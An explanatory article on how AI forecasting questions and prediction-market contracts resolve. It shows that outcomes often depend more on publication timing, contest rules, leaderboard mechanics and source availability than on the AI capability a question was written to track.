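# Forecasting how an AI question will resolve instead of the capability it was written to track

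## How a forecast can be accurate and say little about AI capability

AI forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events in artificial intelligence, such as whether a model will reach a given exam score by a given date, which company will lead a ranking at the end of the year, or when a laboratory will release its next system. On public forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, people submit probabilities, and the platform combines them and scores their accuracy. On public prediction markets such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and onlookers read the price as a probability. Those onlookers usually want to learn about the technology itself, for instance how soon AI systems will be able to do a certain kind of work.

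Nobody can directly look up whether an AI capability exists, so the question writer substitutes something that can be checked on a particular day, such as a score in a published paper, a company's announcement, or a line on a web page. The target capability is the one the question writer wanted to learn about. The resolution mechanism is everything between that capability existing and an official answer. Forecasters earn points or money by predicting the official answer, and sometimes they can do this best by studying the mechanism and hardly thinking about the capability.

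### How a question gets its answer

A forecasting question has a title, usually some background, and resolution criteria. The criteria are the written rules that set what counts as each answer, the deadline, and the source used to decide, which may be a web page, a report or an organisation. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract, and the background section cannot override them. Polymarket warns traders to read the rules before trading because the title only describes the question.

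Once the event has happened or the deadline has passed, a resolver (a person, a platform or a vote) applies the criteria and resolves the question as Yes, No, a number, a date or void. On Metaculus only the administrators can do this. They void a question as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish the facts, and as "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question rested on an assumption that failed, such as that some organisation would publish a figure. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, each contract on that exchange names its rules and its source, and Kalshi itself determines the outcome, with the timing depending mostly on how quickly the source delivers its data. Polymarket settles its event markets through an optimistic oracle, a system that accepts a proposed answer unless someone disputes it. Anyone can propose an answer by putting up a bond, typically $750, and the answer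 stands if nobody disputes it within two hours. After two successive disputes, the holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the answer.

Forecasting platforms combine individual forecasts into a single number. Metaculus publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Polymarket's number comes from trading. A share in the winning side pays $1 and a share in the losing side pays nothing, so a price of 25 cents corresponds to a 25% chance. The site displays the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. If those are 34 cents and 40 cents, it shows 37%. A trader who thinks Yes has a 60% chance and can buy at 40 cents expects to make 20 cents a share.

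Scores do for forecasters what profits do for traders. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 after a Yes and 0.64 after a No, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. For a set of N forecasts f with outcomes o, University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the average:

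Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Metaculus bases its scores on a different formula, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Both rules are what statisticians call proper, meaning that forecasters do best on average by submitting what they believe. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a perfect forecast earns 100 points and a 50% forecast earns 0. Someone who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening expects 28 points from submitting 80% and only 21 from submitting 90%.

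A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting their true beliefs about how the question will resolve, whether or not they have considered the target capability. If anything, tournament prizes draw attention away from the capability, because Metaculus ranks entrants by how far they beat one another on the same questions, and an entrant can do that as surely by knowing a conference's publication calendar as by understanding machine learning. A good record is also hard to interpret on its own. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that a hit rate depends entirely on how difficult the questions were, so the only sound comparison is between forecasters. Comparing forecasters identifies the better one but doesn't show what that forecaster knew.

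### Trivial pathways

In 2019, a group that had spent a year writing AI forecasting questions released an open database of 76 of them and a catalogue of how earlier questions, including many of its own, had gone wrong. One entry was the "trivial pathway", a way for a question to resolve that is unrelated to the target capability but accounts for most of the uncertainty in the outcome.

The first example concerned Angry Birds, a mobile game in which the player catapults birds at flimsy structures. The question asked when a program with no hand-coded knowledge of the game would play it better than any human. Whoever wrote the question presumably cared about what makes the game hard for a machine, such as predicting how a tower will fall. But few people were working on the problem, and performance at the yearly research competition had declined over the years. A sensible forecaster would have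 ignored the physics and asked whether anyone with enough money and skill would try. Metaculus has also listed a question on when an AI will surpass the best human players of Angry Birds, with the date 31 January 2026 beside it.

Another example is a question about how sample-efficient the best agent for the video game Dota 2 would be in 2020, meaning how little practice it would need to play well. OpenAI (2019) had trained its agent, OpenAI Five, on thousands of graphics processors over several months, and in April 2019 the agent beat the world champions. Probably few other groups could have paid for a rival, so the answer depended largely on whether OpenAI would build another agent. OpenAI's description of its public matches that April as a "final test" suggested that it would not. A forecaster could have drawn a sound conclusion from that phrase without knowing anything about reinforcement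 learning, the trial-and-error training method whose progress the question was supposed to track.

The remaining example was the question of whether, in some two-year interval before 2024, the computation used in the largest AI experiment would fail to grow 32-fold, which means doubling about every five months. The interesting uncertainties were how well training spreads across many chips and what the chips cost. But a forecaster could do well by counting how often anyone runs a record-sized experiment. If such runs are rare and irregular, two years can pass without one even if the underlying economics haven't changed.

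In an example about the board game Othello the capability is very likely there and the answer is still No. Suppose that in 2000 somebody forecast that by 2020 a program would reach superhuman play purely by playing against itself. The methods of 2020 could very plausibly have done it. Nobody took the trouble to build a strong Othello program that way, so on a strict reading the forecast was wrong. Considerations about who will pursue which project "screen off" considerations about technical progress: once a forecaster knows whether anyone will try, learning more about the difficulty of the task barely moves the forecast. (The same group proposed letting a council of experts rule on what somebody could have built.)

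This failure is easily confused with two others from the same catalogue, ambiguity and spurious resolution. A question is ambiguous when careful readers disagree about what its words require, as they would if it used "AGI" without defining it. A closely related problem is a question that doesn't specify how to resolve some outcome. Suppose the criteria require a journal article finding that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than human transcribers, and an article finds this for business meetings but the reverse almost everywhere else. Nobody can then say how the question should resolve. A resolution is spurious when an event satisfies the question's wording but has nothing to do with what the question's writer had in mind. In the catalogue's example, a question on whether a government will nationalise an AI laboratory resolves Yes because the United States takes over General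 Motors for its car factories, and General Motors happens to own a self-driving research division.

Even if the Angry Birds question were worded flawlessly and the eventual winner were exactly the sort of program its author imagined, most of the forecasting would still have been about the funding of a hobby competition. Ambiguity and spurious resolution make the answer itself faulty, but a question with a trivial pathway can have an indisputable answer and still leave forecasters mostly uncertain about something other than AI capability.

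A rule that makes a forecasting question clearer can also change what is being forecast. In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Juan Gil of Rethink Priorities describes a contract on the exchange Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. To avoid disputes, the rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm that a missile had left North Korean airspace. North Korea launched a missile, but the Department told the exchange it would make no statement because the specifics were a matter of national security, and the contract settled No. Naming a source had made the question clear, but it also made the outcome depend on whether the Department would confirm a launch. Gil does not blame the exchange much, because Pentagon statements usually do track launches, and this seems fair. Still, nobody reading the price beforehand could tell how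 much of it reflected doubt that North Korea would launch and how much reflected doubt that the Pentagon would confirm it.

Metaculus acknowledges a version of this problem in its rules. Some questions are meant to track what a particular body does or says, while others are meant to track the truth and use a source as a good enough proxy. Metaculus concedes that in many cases it is unclear which the question's author intended.

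Counting clean resolutions will not show whether questions track the capability they were written to track. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write and resolve 1,499 questions on current affairs and estimated that about 4% would need to be voided, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. This is a useful measure of clarity, but by that measure the missile contract would have been a success, because it produced a definite answer under its own rules.

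### Dafoe's test of an accurate indicator

Clarity and relevance to the target come apart neatly in Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. An appendix sets out what a good forecasting target needs, and it lists being "well specified" and being an "accurate" indicator as separate requirements. For specification Dafoe borrows a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock: a clairvoyant who could see the future should be able to answer the question without having to ask what it meant. For accuracy he uses two conditional probabilities. Let E be the important event, or its near occurrence, and let Y be the question resolving Yes. Then both of these should be close to 1:

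P(Y | E), the chance of a Yes given that the important event has occurred or nearly so;

P(not-Y | not-E), the chance of a No given that it has not.

When P(Y | E) is low, capabilities often arrive without the question resolving yes. Angry Birds and Othello fail in this way. Dafoe says one cause of such noise is that a target may or may not take on symbolic importance for researchers, which is much like the point about who will bother. When P(not-Y | not-E) is low, the question often resolves yes without the important event. Dafoe worries here about gaming, which is reaching the target when the important event isn't near, for instance by tuning a system to one benchmark. Traders can also game a question. Gil passes on a story about a Polymarket contract on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. The count was the difference between two totals, so it fell with every deletion.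 During a live stream, somebody tipped Soulja Boy a couple of hundred dollars and offered more if he would delete tweets. He deleted many, and at least one trader made $30,000.

Dafoe also wants targets whose probability is not too far from 50%, arguing that observers learn most about forecasters and the world from events that could go either way. This advice needs to be combined with his accuracy condition. If a capability certainly exists and there is a 50% chance that it will be published, a question that resolves on publication has a probability of 50%, but its answer provides no information about the capability.

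### A question with two conditions

Suppose a question resolves Yes if someone reports, before the end of the year, an AI system that can do a certain task. Suppose also that there is a 0.8 chance that such a system will exist in time and, if it does, a 0.25 chance that someone will test it and publish a qualifying report before the deadline. The probability of Yes is then 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20.

Now compare three forecasters. All of them know these odds, and two of them have one extra piece of inside knowledge each.

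| What the forecaster knows | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the odds | 20% | 0.16 |
| The odds, and whether the capability exists | 25% if it does, 0% if not | 0.15 |
| The odds, and whether a report would appear | 80% if it would, 0% if not | 0.04 |

An honest forecast of probability p has an expected Brier score of p × (1 − p), which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in the top row. The forecaster with inside knowledge of the capability forecasts 25% in the four cases out of five where it exists, with an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and scores a perfect 0 in the fifth, which averages 0.15. The forecaster with inside knowledge of the report forecasts 80% in one case out of four, with an expected score of 0.16, and scores 0 in the other three, which averages 0.04.

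Knowing for certain whether the capability exists therefore improves the score by only 0.01, compared with 0.12 for knowing whether it would be reported. Suppose a forecaster knows so little about AI that they put the capability at 50%, but knows whether a report would appear. They forecast 50% in one case out of four and 0% in the rest, for an expected score of about 0.06. That is much better than the score of an expert who knows only whether the capability exists.

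Readers also learn little about the capability from the outcome. Informativeness is how much a forecast or an outcome should change a reader's belief about the target capability. *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, uses a related measure, the "Value of Information" that a question provides about some later outcome. Informativeness can be measured in bits, where one bit is what a person learns from the toss of a fair coin. The outcome of this question provides about 0.72 bits in total, of which roughly 0.07 concern the capability and roughly 0.54 concern the report. The small remainder concerns the two in combination.

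By Bayes' rule, a No barely changes belief in the capability. A No has probability 0.8, and the capability is present without a report in 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 of all cases, so belief in the capability falls from 80% to 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%. Belief that the capability, if present, would have been reported falls from 25% to about 6%. A Yes would raise belief in the capability to 100%, but readers will see one only a fifth of the time, and otherwise they learn almost nothing about the capability. In Dafoe's terms, the question passes on P(not-Y | not-E), which is 1, and fails badly on P(Y | E), which is 0.25.

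The forecast is even less helpful to someone who sees only the number. A 20% forecast could mean that the capability is 80% likely but would have only a 25% chance of being reported, or that it is 20% likely and certain to be reported. If the question can resolve Yes only when the capability exists, the forecast implies only that the capability is at least 20% likely.

Questions that depend on reports can still be informative about capability when a report is likely. If the chance of a report rises from 0.25 to 0.9 and nothing else changes, P(Yes) becomes 0.72 and a No lowers belief in the capability from 80% to about 29%. Knowing about the capability then helps a forecaster more than knowing about the report (expected scores of about 0.07 and 0.14, where lower is better). Assuming independence is also a simplification. A laboratory with a striking result has reasons to publish it, which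 makes the absence of a report stronger evidence against the capability, but it may also have commercial or security reasons to keep quiet. P(Y | E) depends on how likely a report is if the capability exists, and a question's author can usually only guess at that.

### Where the mechanism can decide the outcome

"A report appears" covered several separate events. Once an AI system can do something, there can be as many as six stages before a question resolves Yes: testing, publication, release, listing, checking and ruling. Not every question involves all six. If one did, and a real capability had an independent 90% chance of passing each stage, the probability of a Yes resolution given that the capability exists, P(Y | E), would be only 0.53.

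First, somebody has to run the system on the task under conditions that meet the criteria. Angry Birds and Othello did not get past this step. The result then has to become public before the deadline in an acceptable form, which may be a journal article or, as with the missile, an official statement. Many questions count only systems that outsiders can use, so the company also has to decide to release the system, and a capability that exists inside a laboratory in November may not count until the spring. If the source is a ranking, the people who run it have to list the system, and they choose when to list it and which version to include.

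Checking the answer can fail even when every earlier step has worked, because the source may lack the data on the day. An expert forecaster reviewed 100 of the questions that Bosse and colleagues had generated and judged that 3 needed to be voided. In all 3 the data were unavailable, once because a US government shutdown had halted their collection and twice because the named source did not publish the required figure. The last step is deciding whether the facts fit the question's wording, and the Metaculus competition rules reserve that decision to the company's "sole discretion".

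## Benchmark-record tournaments: predicting who will publish, and when

Researchers score AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and call the best published score the state of the art. The organisers of the first sizeable AI forecasting tournaments relied on these records, presumably because a published score is a definite number and seems to describe what AI can do. But a record changes only when somebody tests a system on the benchmark and publishes a better score, so forecasters have to predict what researchers will test and publish, in addition to how capable AI will be.

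### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus. The tournament opened in December 2020 with $50,000 in prizes, and Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) gave its aim as "a highly accurate map of the future of AI". The tournament had three rounds of about 30 questions each, looking roughly 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. Under Metaculus' rules, entrants had two months to submit forecasts in each round and had to answer every question to qualify for that round's prizes.

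Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, sorted the questions into four kinds by what they asked forecasters to predict: the best published score on a benchmark, the number of papers in a subfield posted to the preprint server arXiv, the amount of computing power available (for instance, in the machines on TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers), and economic figures such as technology companies' market value.

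By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. In the analysis on Open Philanthropy's site, the crowd's forecasts had an average log score of 0.701 when the questions closed, against 2.17 for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus, which are questions whose answer is a number or date on a scale. The score compares the crowd's forecast with a uniform guess, which spreads its probability evenly over the whole range the question allows:

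log score = ln (density the forecast gave to the true answer / density a uniform guess gave to it)

A uniform guess scores 0. If the logarithm is natural, as in Metaculus's current scores, 0.701 means that the crowd typically put about twice as much probability around the right answer as a uniform guess would. A forecaster who correctly picked the half of the range that held the answer, but could narrow it no further, would have scored 0.69. An average of 2.17 means nearly nine times as much probability as a uniform guess, roughly equivalent to correctly narrowing the answer to a ninth of the range.

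About 70% of the forecasts scored above 0, meaning they beat a uniform guess. Even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice would beat a uniform guess only two times in three, because unlikely totals sometimes come up. Comparing scores at closing time is also a little unfair to this tournament, because many of its questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. However, Prieto found no sign that questions with longer waits scored worse. In an earlier set of AI questions, from 2019 and 2020, a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.766 on continuous questions, though only 11 of those had resolved.

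Overall, the forecasts leaned neither high nor low, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and paper counts. They also slightly overestimated the economic figures, though this could be chance. Prieto offers one possible reading, that AI was improving quickly on well-defined tests while attention and economic effects lagged behind, but doubts it because the supercomputers on the TOP500 list mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month window may depend more on conference schedules than on growth in the field.

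The paper-count questions came closest in this tournament to forecasting a resolution mechanism with no capability attached. For "few-shot learning", meaning learning from a handful of examples, Metaculus (2020) shows a crowd forecast of 749 papers over six months and a result of 744. The forecast was very accurate, but it would have told a reader almost nothing about how well any system learned this way. For a two-year window, Metaculus shows a forecast of about 4,410 papers and a result of about 4,090. As a group, the paper-count forecasts tended to be too high, so attention to the mechanism did not guarantee accuracy, even on questions that were about little else.

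A single publication could make a benchmark forecast wrong. One question asked for the record in June 2021 on COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs. The crowd expected essentially no change, with half its probability between 57.32 and 57.61. Then a new paper raised the record to 58.7, and the forecast scored −2.61, far worse than a uniform guess. The crowd had in effect predicted that nobody would publish a better result in time. The 1.3-point difference that led to this score was only a minor advance in computer vision. Not every large miss happened this way, and Prieto thought none of the biggest came from a paper published the day before the deadline.

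### The MATH record and the last day of June

This happened in a smaller contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, set up in August 2021 on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the records on four benchmarks for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The two best known are MATH and MMLU. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH, which consists of 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions and requires a system to produce the exact final answer. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams ranging from high school to professional level. Steinhardt reported the first year's results in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022).

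| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10, images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Something Something v2, video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges they had thought 90% likely to contain the answer. Steinhardt considered whether the tournament was to blame, since prizes averaged about $80 per participant for each benchmark, Hypermind's interface limited how wide a forecast could be, and the forecasters may not have been good enough. He still concluded that the progress was surprising. He had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a separate MATH forecast, and they gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026. Eli Lifland, another experienced forecaster, replied that even without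 Hypermind's limits the result would very likely have been above his own 95th percentile. Steinhardt also admitted that the result was far above anything he had expected.

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a language model that Google had trained further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) announced the result on Google's research blog on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline, and SiliconANGLE (2022) reported it the same day. The contest rules accepted results from a laboratory's official blog and did not require the model to be public. Steinhardt says he was told the timing was a coincidence.

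If Google had waited until the middle of July to publish, the question would very probably have resolved at 6.9%, which Dyer and Gur-Ari list as the previous published best. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper behind the announcement, reports higher scores for two older models, 8.8% for Google's PaLM and 19.1% for OpenAI's davinci-002, but those scores would have been delayed too. Drori and colleagues had also tackled MATH, but only 90 of its problems.

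The forecast of 12.7% would then have been about 6 points too high instead of nearly 38 points too low. Commentators could have concluded that forecasters were too optimistic about AI and mathematics, even though the same models would have existed on the same day. Davinci-002, for example, could already beat the crowd's forecast, but nobody had published a score for it until the Minerva paper.

A later announcement would not have hidden the error for long, though. In 2021 the Hypermind forecasters expected a MATH score of just over 50% by June 2025. The record at the start of 2025 was 94.8%, according to a later Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021). That gap is too large for any plausible publishing delay to close. Publication dates can decide how a question about one particular June resolves, but they may matter little over four years,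 provided that researchers keep testing their systems on the benchmark.

Minerva's timing also complicates comparisons between groups of forecasters. Karger and colleagues asked AI experts and "superforecasters", generalists with strong track records, to predict the MATH record for 2024. In the first stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile was only 55%. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) took this as a sign of poor intuitions about AI, but noted that the experts may have done better just because they had heard about Minerva in time.

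### What has to happen before a record moves

A "best published score" depends on capability, but also on how interested researchers are in the benchmark, when they publish, the contest's rules, and how well the resolver's list is maintained.

Researchers' interest matters most on a new benchmark. A commenter on Steinhardt's first review recalled that when people made their MATH forecasts, the only available results were for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and nobody had yet tried the better prompting methods. The commenter also cited LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper introducing it. A low record on a test that few people have attempted is weak evidence that the test is hard, so the forecasters had good reason to spread their MATH predictions more widely.

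Steinhardt accounted for this in his own July 2022 forecasts. He counted about 1.7 major language-model papers a year since 2019 and guessed that about 1.1 papers a year would make a serious attempt on mathematics. If papers arrive at random at a steady average rate r, the chance of none in a year is e^(−r), which gives 18% for the language-model papers and 33% for the mathematics papers. Multiplying the two would give about a 6% chance of a year with neither. He put the chance of no significant progress on MATH at roughly 12%, because gaps in the two kinds of research are probably correlated and because developers might not test a new language model on MATH.

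Steinhardt combined these counts with technical estimates of how much larger models, better prompting and more mathematical training data would help. This worked fairly well. The MATH record for June 2023 was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU record at the 66th. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, he cautions that two results are not many, but his reasoning also held up when he checked it step by step. MATH had improved because OpenAI built GPT-4 and researchers then trained it further on mathematics, and he thought neither step had been certain, even in hindsight.

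The contest rules also affected the MATH result, which resolved at 69.6% based on *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The paper included a method that raised performance by about another 10%, but the higher score did not count because the researchers had trained on data that the rules excluded. According to Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the crowd's median had been 76.3%, with the middle half of its probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. The eligible score fell just below that range, and the disqualified one would have been close to the median or a few points above it.

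Another argument was about calculators. A reader of Steinhardt's second review pointed to a paper from August 2023 in which GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH with a tool for running code. The reply was that somebody had ruled out calculators in early 2022, in a comment under a related Metaculus question. Excluding them was sensible because many competition problems become easy if a program can try a thousand possible answers, so a score with code no longer measures the sort of problem-solving that MATH was supposed to test. But forecasters also had to know about the comment.

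MMLU had the opposite problem, because known improvements had not been written up. In July 2022 Minerva was much stronger on the scientific subjects than Chinchilla, the DeepMind model that held the overall record of 67.5%. Taking the higher of the two models' scores on each subject would have given about 74.2%. Steinhardt therefore thought Hypermind's forecast of 72.5% for the following year was too low, but he had to allow for the chance that no company would train one model with both strengths. By June 2023 several other techniques looked likely to raise MMLU scores, but they did not affect the resolution because nobody had formally documented them.

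Inside information can remove both kinds of uncertainty. One participant in the Hypermind contest didn't forecast on the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. If they had, their forecast would have been informative about capability because it would have leaked the score. Some readers thought that a prediction market should welcome such trades, while others replied that employees and early testers have promised to keep secrets.

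Both benchmarks now have little room left for improvement. The latest resolved MATH record on Metaculus is the 94.8% from January 2025, where the crowd had predicted 95%. The 94.6% that Metaculus lists for MMLU is a crowd forecast, not a measured score. In *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, from July 2025, an OpenAI researcher places MATH early in a progression of harder and harder problems. MATH problems take the best humans about a minute, compared with about 100 minutes for problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another percentage point on MATH would now be very weak evidence of how far AI mathematics has come.

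### The closure of Papers with Code

Even after a result is published, someone has to find it. For years the convenient place to look was Papers with Code, a free website that linked machine-learning papers to their software and listed the record on each benchmark. It was never complete, and the commenter who brought up LAMBADA warned of missing data. Meta, which owned the site, closed it in July 2025. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) reports that the leaderboards are gone and that the old address leads to a page of trending papers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. CodeSOTA has a stake in this account because it promotes itself as a successor, but Coursera also dates the closure to July 2025 and adds that the old data remain public.

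For a question that relied on Papers with Code, the archive could still supply a record from before July 2025, but not a later one. PulseAugur's *Papers with Code revived, continues as AI research hub*, a machine-written news summary, reports that the site has reopened at a new address. The reopening alone does not show that anyone has filled the gap in the old tables or that a resolver would accept the new ones.

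Some questions from the Metaculus tournament are still unresolved. Metaculus' *What will the be the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet* (2020), about a well-known photograph-labelling test, is due to resolve on 13 December 2026. Anyone who planned to settle it using Papers with Code will now have to search the papers directly or choose another list, and two careful people could find different records. The crowd's median forecasts, which Metaculus (2021) lists beside a question about the COCO record, were 91.9% for December 2024 and 93.7% for December 2026. These differ by only 1.8 points, so missing one paper could change the result by as much as two years of expected progress.

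## Markets on which company tops a leaderboard

A public online leaderboard avoids one weakness of benchmark records because its ranking can change without anyone writing a paper. Traders most often use Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, which began as a side project of Berkeley academics and later became a company, according to Contrary Research. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer, and Arena ranks the models from these votes. Polymarket and Kalshi both offer monthly contracts on which company will rank first.

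Polymarket's December 2025 contract drew $36.3 million in trading, according to *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), an article on DeFi Rate, a comparison site that earns commissions from the exchanges. Trading has since fallen, and the October 2026 contract drew $4.2 million. Kalshi's monthly contracts on named models have passed $2 million only once.

Kalshi encourages people to read such prices as information about the technology. Its *OAIGOOGLE* (2024), a filing with the US regulator, describes a contract on the gap between OpenAI's and Google's best Arena scores as one on their "difference in capability". In PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (2025), a company spokesman calls Kalshi's markets "a source of truth" about the likelihood of events, including progress in AI models.

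### What the contracts pay on

The rules define "best AI model" as the model ranked first on one leaderboard at one moment. Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?* (2026) pays on whichever model is first on Arena's overall text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 August. A model that leads all month but ranks second at noon that day loses. Arena also ranks models for coding, images and other work, but those rankings don't count. When two new OpenAI models joined Arena's coding index in November 2026, DeFi Rate warned readers that this was no evidence about the text contract.

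A trader also has to look at the right version of the text table. By default Arena applies style control, an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers, and Polymarket's main contracts use the table without it. They also skip any model marked "AutoEval", whatever rank or score it displays. (The label presumably means that the score comes from automated judging and not from votes.)

If two models share the top rank, Polymarket compares their scores, including decimals that the page rounds away. If those are also equal, it goes by alphabetical order. In the contract on named models, "claude-opus-4-6" would beat "claude-opus-4-6-thinking" because its name is shorter. In the contract on companies, Google would beat xAI. An exact tie on unrounded scores must be very unlikely, but the rules for October 2025, copied in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*, used alphabetical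 order to settle any tie on the "Arena Score" and didn't mention hidden decimals. By June 2026 Polymarket had switched to comparing rank first and score second, as Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* shows.

Kalshi checks Arena's leaderboard at 10 a.m. *TOPMODEL*, Kalshi's terms for its contract on named models, uses the "Rank (UB)" column. Ties go to the model with the higher score, then the one with more votes, then the one released earlier. A contract still applies if its model is renamed, and Kalshi ignores any corrections Arena makes afterwards. The terms don't mention style control. Traders find the instruction to tick "Remove Style Control" in the listing for the weekly version on the broker Robinhood's page, *Best AI this week* (2026).

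Arena gives each score a margin of error and counts one model as clearly better than another only if the bottom of its range lies above the top of the other's. A model's Rank (UB) is one plus the number of models clearly better than it, so several models can tie for first. No model can be clearly better than the one with the highest score, so the top scorer always has Rank (UB) 1. Kalshi uses Rank (UB) and breaks ties by score, while Polymarket uses the score alone, so at any given moment both methods select the same model unless two scores are exactly equal. DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* (2026) therefore seems mistaken in arguing that the two methods could produce different winners. The two hours between the exchanges' checks are a more likely source of disagreement.

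Rank (UB) matters far more where the rules have no tie-break. Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025* describes a market in which every contract would settle No if there was a tie on Rank (UB). A narrow lead would not have been enough to win, because the leader had to be ahead by more than the margin of error. Kalshi's *TOPAI*, which pays if a company leads at any daily check before a given date, also treats a tie as a failure.

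| Contract | Ranked by | If two tie for first |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, company, October 2025 | Score | Alphabetical order of companies |
| Polymarket, company, December 2026 | Rank | Higher unrounded score, then alphabetical order |
| Kalshi, named model | Rank (UB) | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release |
| Robinhood listing, end of 2025 | Rank (UB) | Every contract settles No |
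| Kalshi, first on any day before a date | Rank (UB) | That day does not count |

If Arena is down at noon, Polymarket waits and uses the first check after the site returns. If Arena never comes back, the outcome depends on the contract. The August 2026 contract would resolve to "Other". The one in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* would use another source, which it does not name. The one in Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* would resolve No. The closure of Papers with Code shows that these clauses could be needed, and none of the three outcomes would have anything to do with AI models.

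### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena fits what statisticians call a Bradley-Terry model, a close relative of the Elo ratings used in chess. Each model gets a score s, and the difference between two scores gives the chance that a voter will prefer one model's answer to the other's:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

Suppose voters prefer model A to model B 60% of the time. The odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1, so the gap between their scores is 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. If B also beats C 60% of the time, the gap between A and C is about 141 points, and the formula predicts that A will beat C about 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Arena estimates all the scores at once, choosing the set that best fits all the votes, so a win over a strong opponent raises a score more than a win over a weak one. Lance's *Mercado de previsão já negocia US$8,7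 milhões* (2026), a Brazilian guide to these markets, explains that votes count only if the voter cast them before learning the models' names.

The gaps at the top are small. On 24 November 2026, the top three models on the text board were Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (1,539 points), Gemini 4 Argon (1,528) and Gemini 4 Neon (1,523). By the formula, a voter would prefer Carbon to Argon 51.6% of the time and Carbon to Neon 52.3% of the time. A user who tried each pair a few dozen times would probably not notice a difference, but a contract on Carbon would pay $1 and a contract on Argon would pay nothing.

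Detecting such a small preference would take roughly 3,800 direct votes between Carbon and Argon, the number needed to distinguish a 51.6% win rate from chance at the usual 95% level. Most votes pair a model with some other opponent, which makes the comparison less direct. As a rough guide, a model's score is uncertain by about 12 points in either direction after 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, and by about 4 after 30,000. A new model can therefore take first place through early luck and lose it as votes accumulate, or start too low and rise to first. Someone holding a contract for the last day of the month is partly betting on how much the scores will have settled by then.

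### Style, listing and private testing

People tend to vote for longer answers with more headings and bullet points. Style control tries to remove that effect by adding terms for length and formatting to the model:

log-odds that A beats B = k × (s_A − s_B) + β × (difference in style)

Here k only converts points into log-odds, and Arena estimates β from the votes. If A beats B 55% of the time, A's raw lead is about 35 points. If A's longer answers add 40 points to that lead, B is ahead by 5 after the adjustment. Both tables rank the same models using the same votes, but they define "better" differently.

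Neither table is obviously the right one. Formatting can make an answer more useful, and the raw table records what people chose. But someone who reads a market price as a measure of reasoning ability would presumably want the effect of padding removed, and the contracts with the most money in them use the raw table. Polymarket also ran a contract for December 2025 with style control on, and Google won both that one and the main contract. According to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, the contract with style control drew $2.4 million, about a fifteenth of what the main one drew.

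Voters' preferences can differ from other measures of ability even when a leaderboard controls for style. *SEAL Showdown Insights* describes how Scale AI entered GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort on a rival leaderboard that also ranks models by people's votes. Other benchmarks suggested that high effort should rank first, but voters put it last of the three, with or without style control. In ordinary chat, people seem to have disliked something that came with the extra reasoning.

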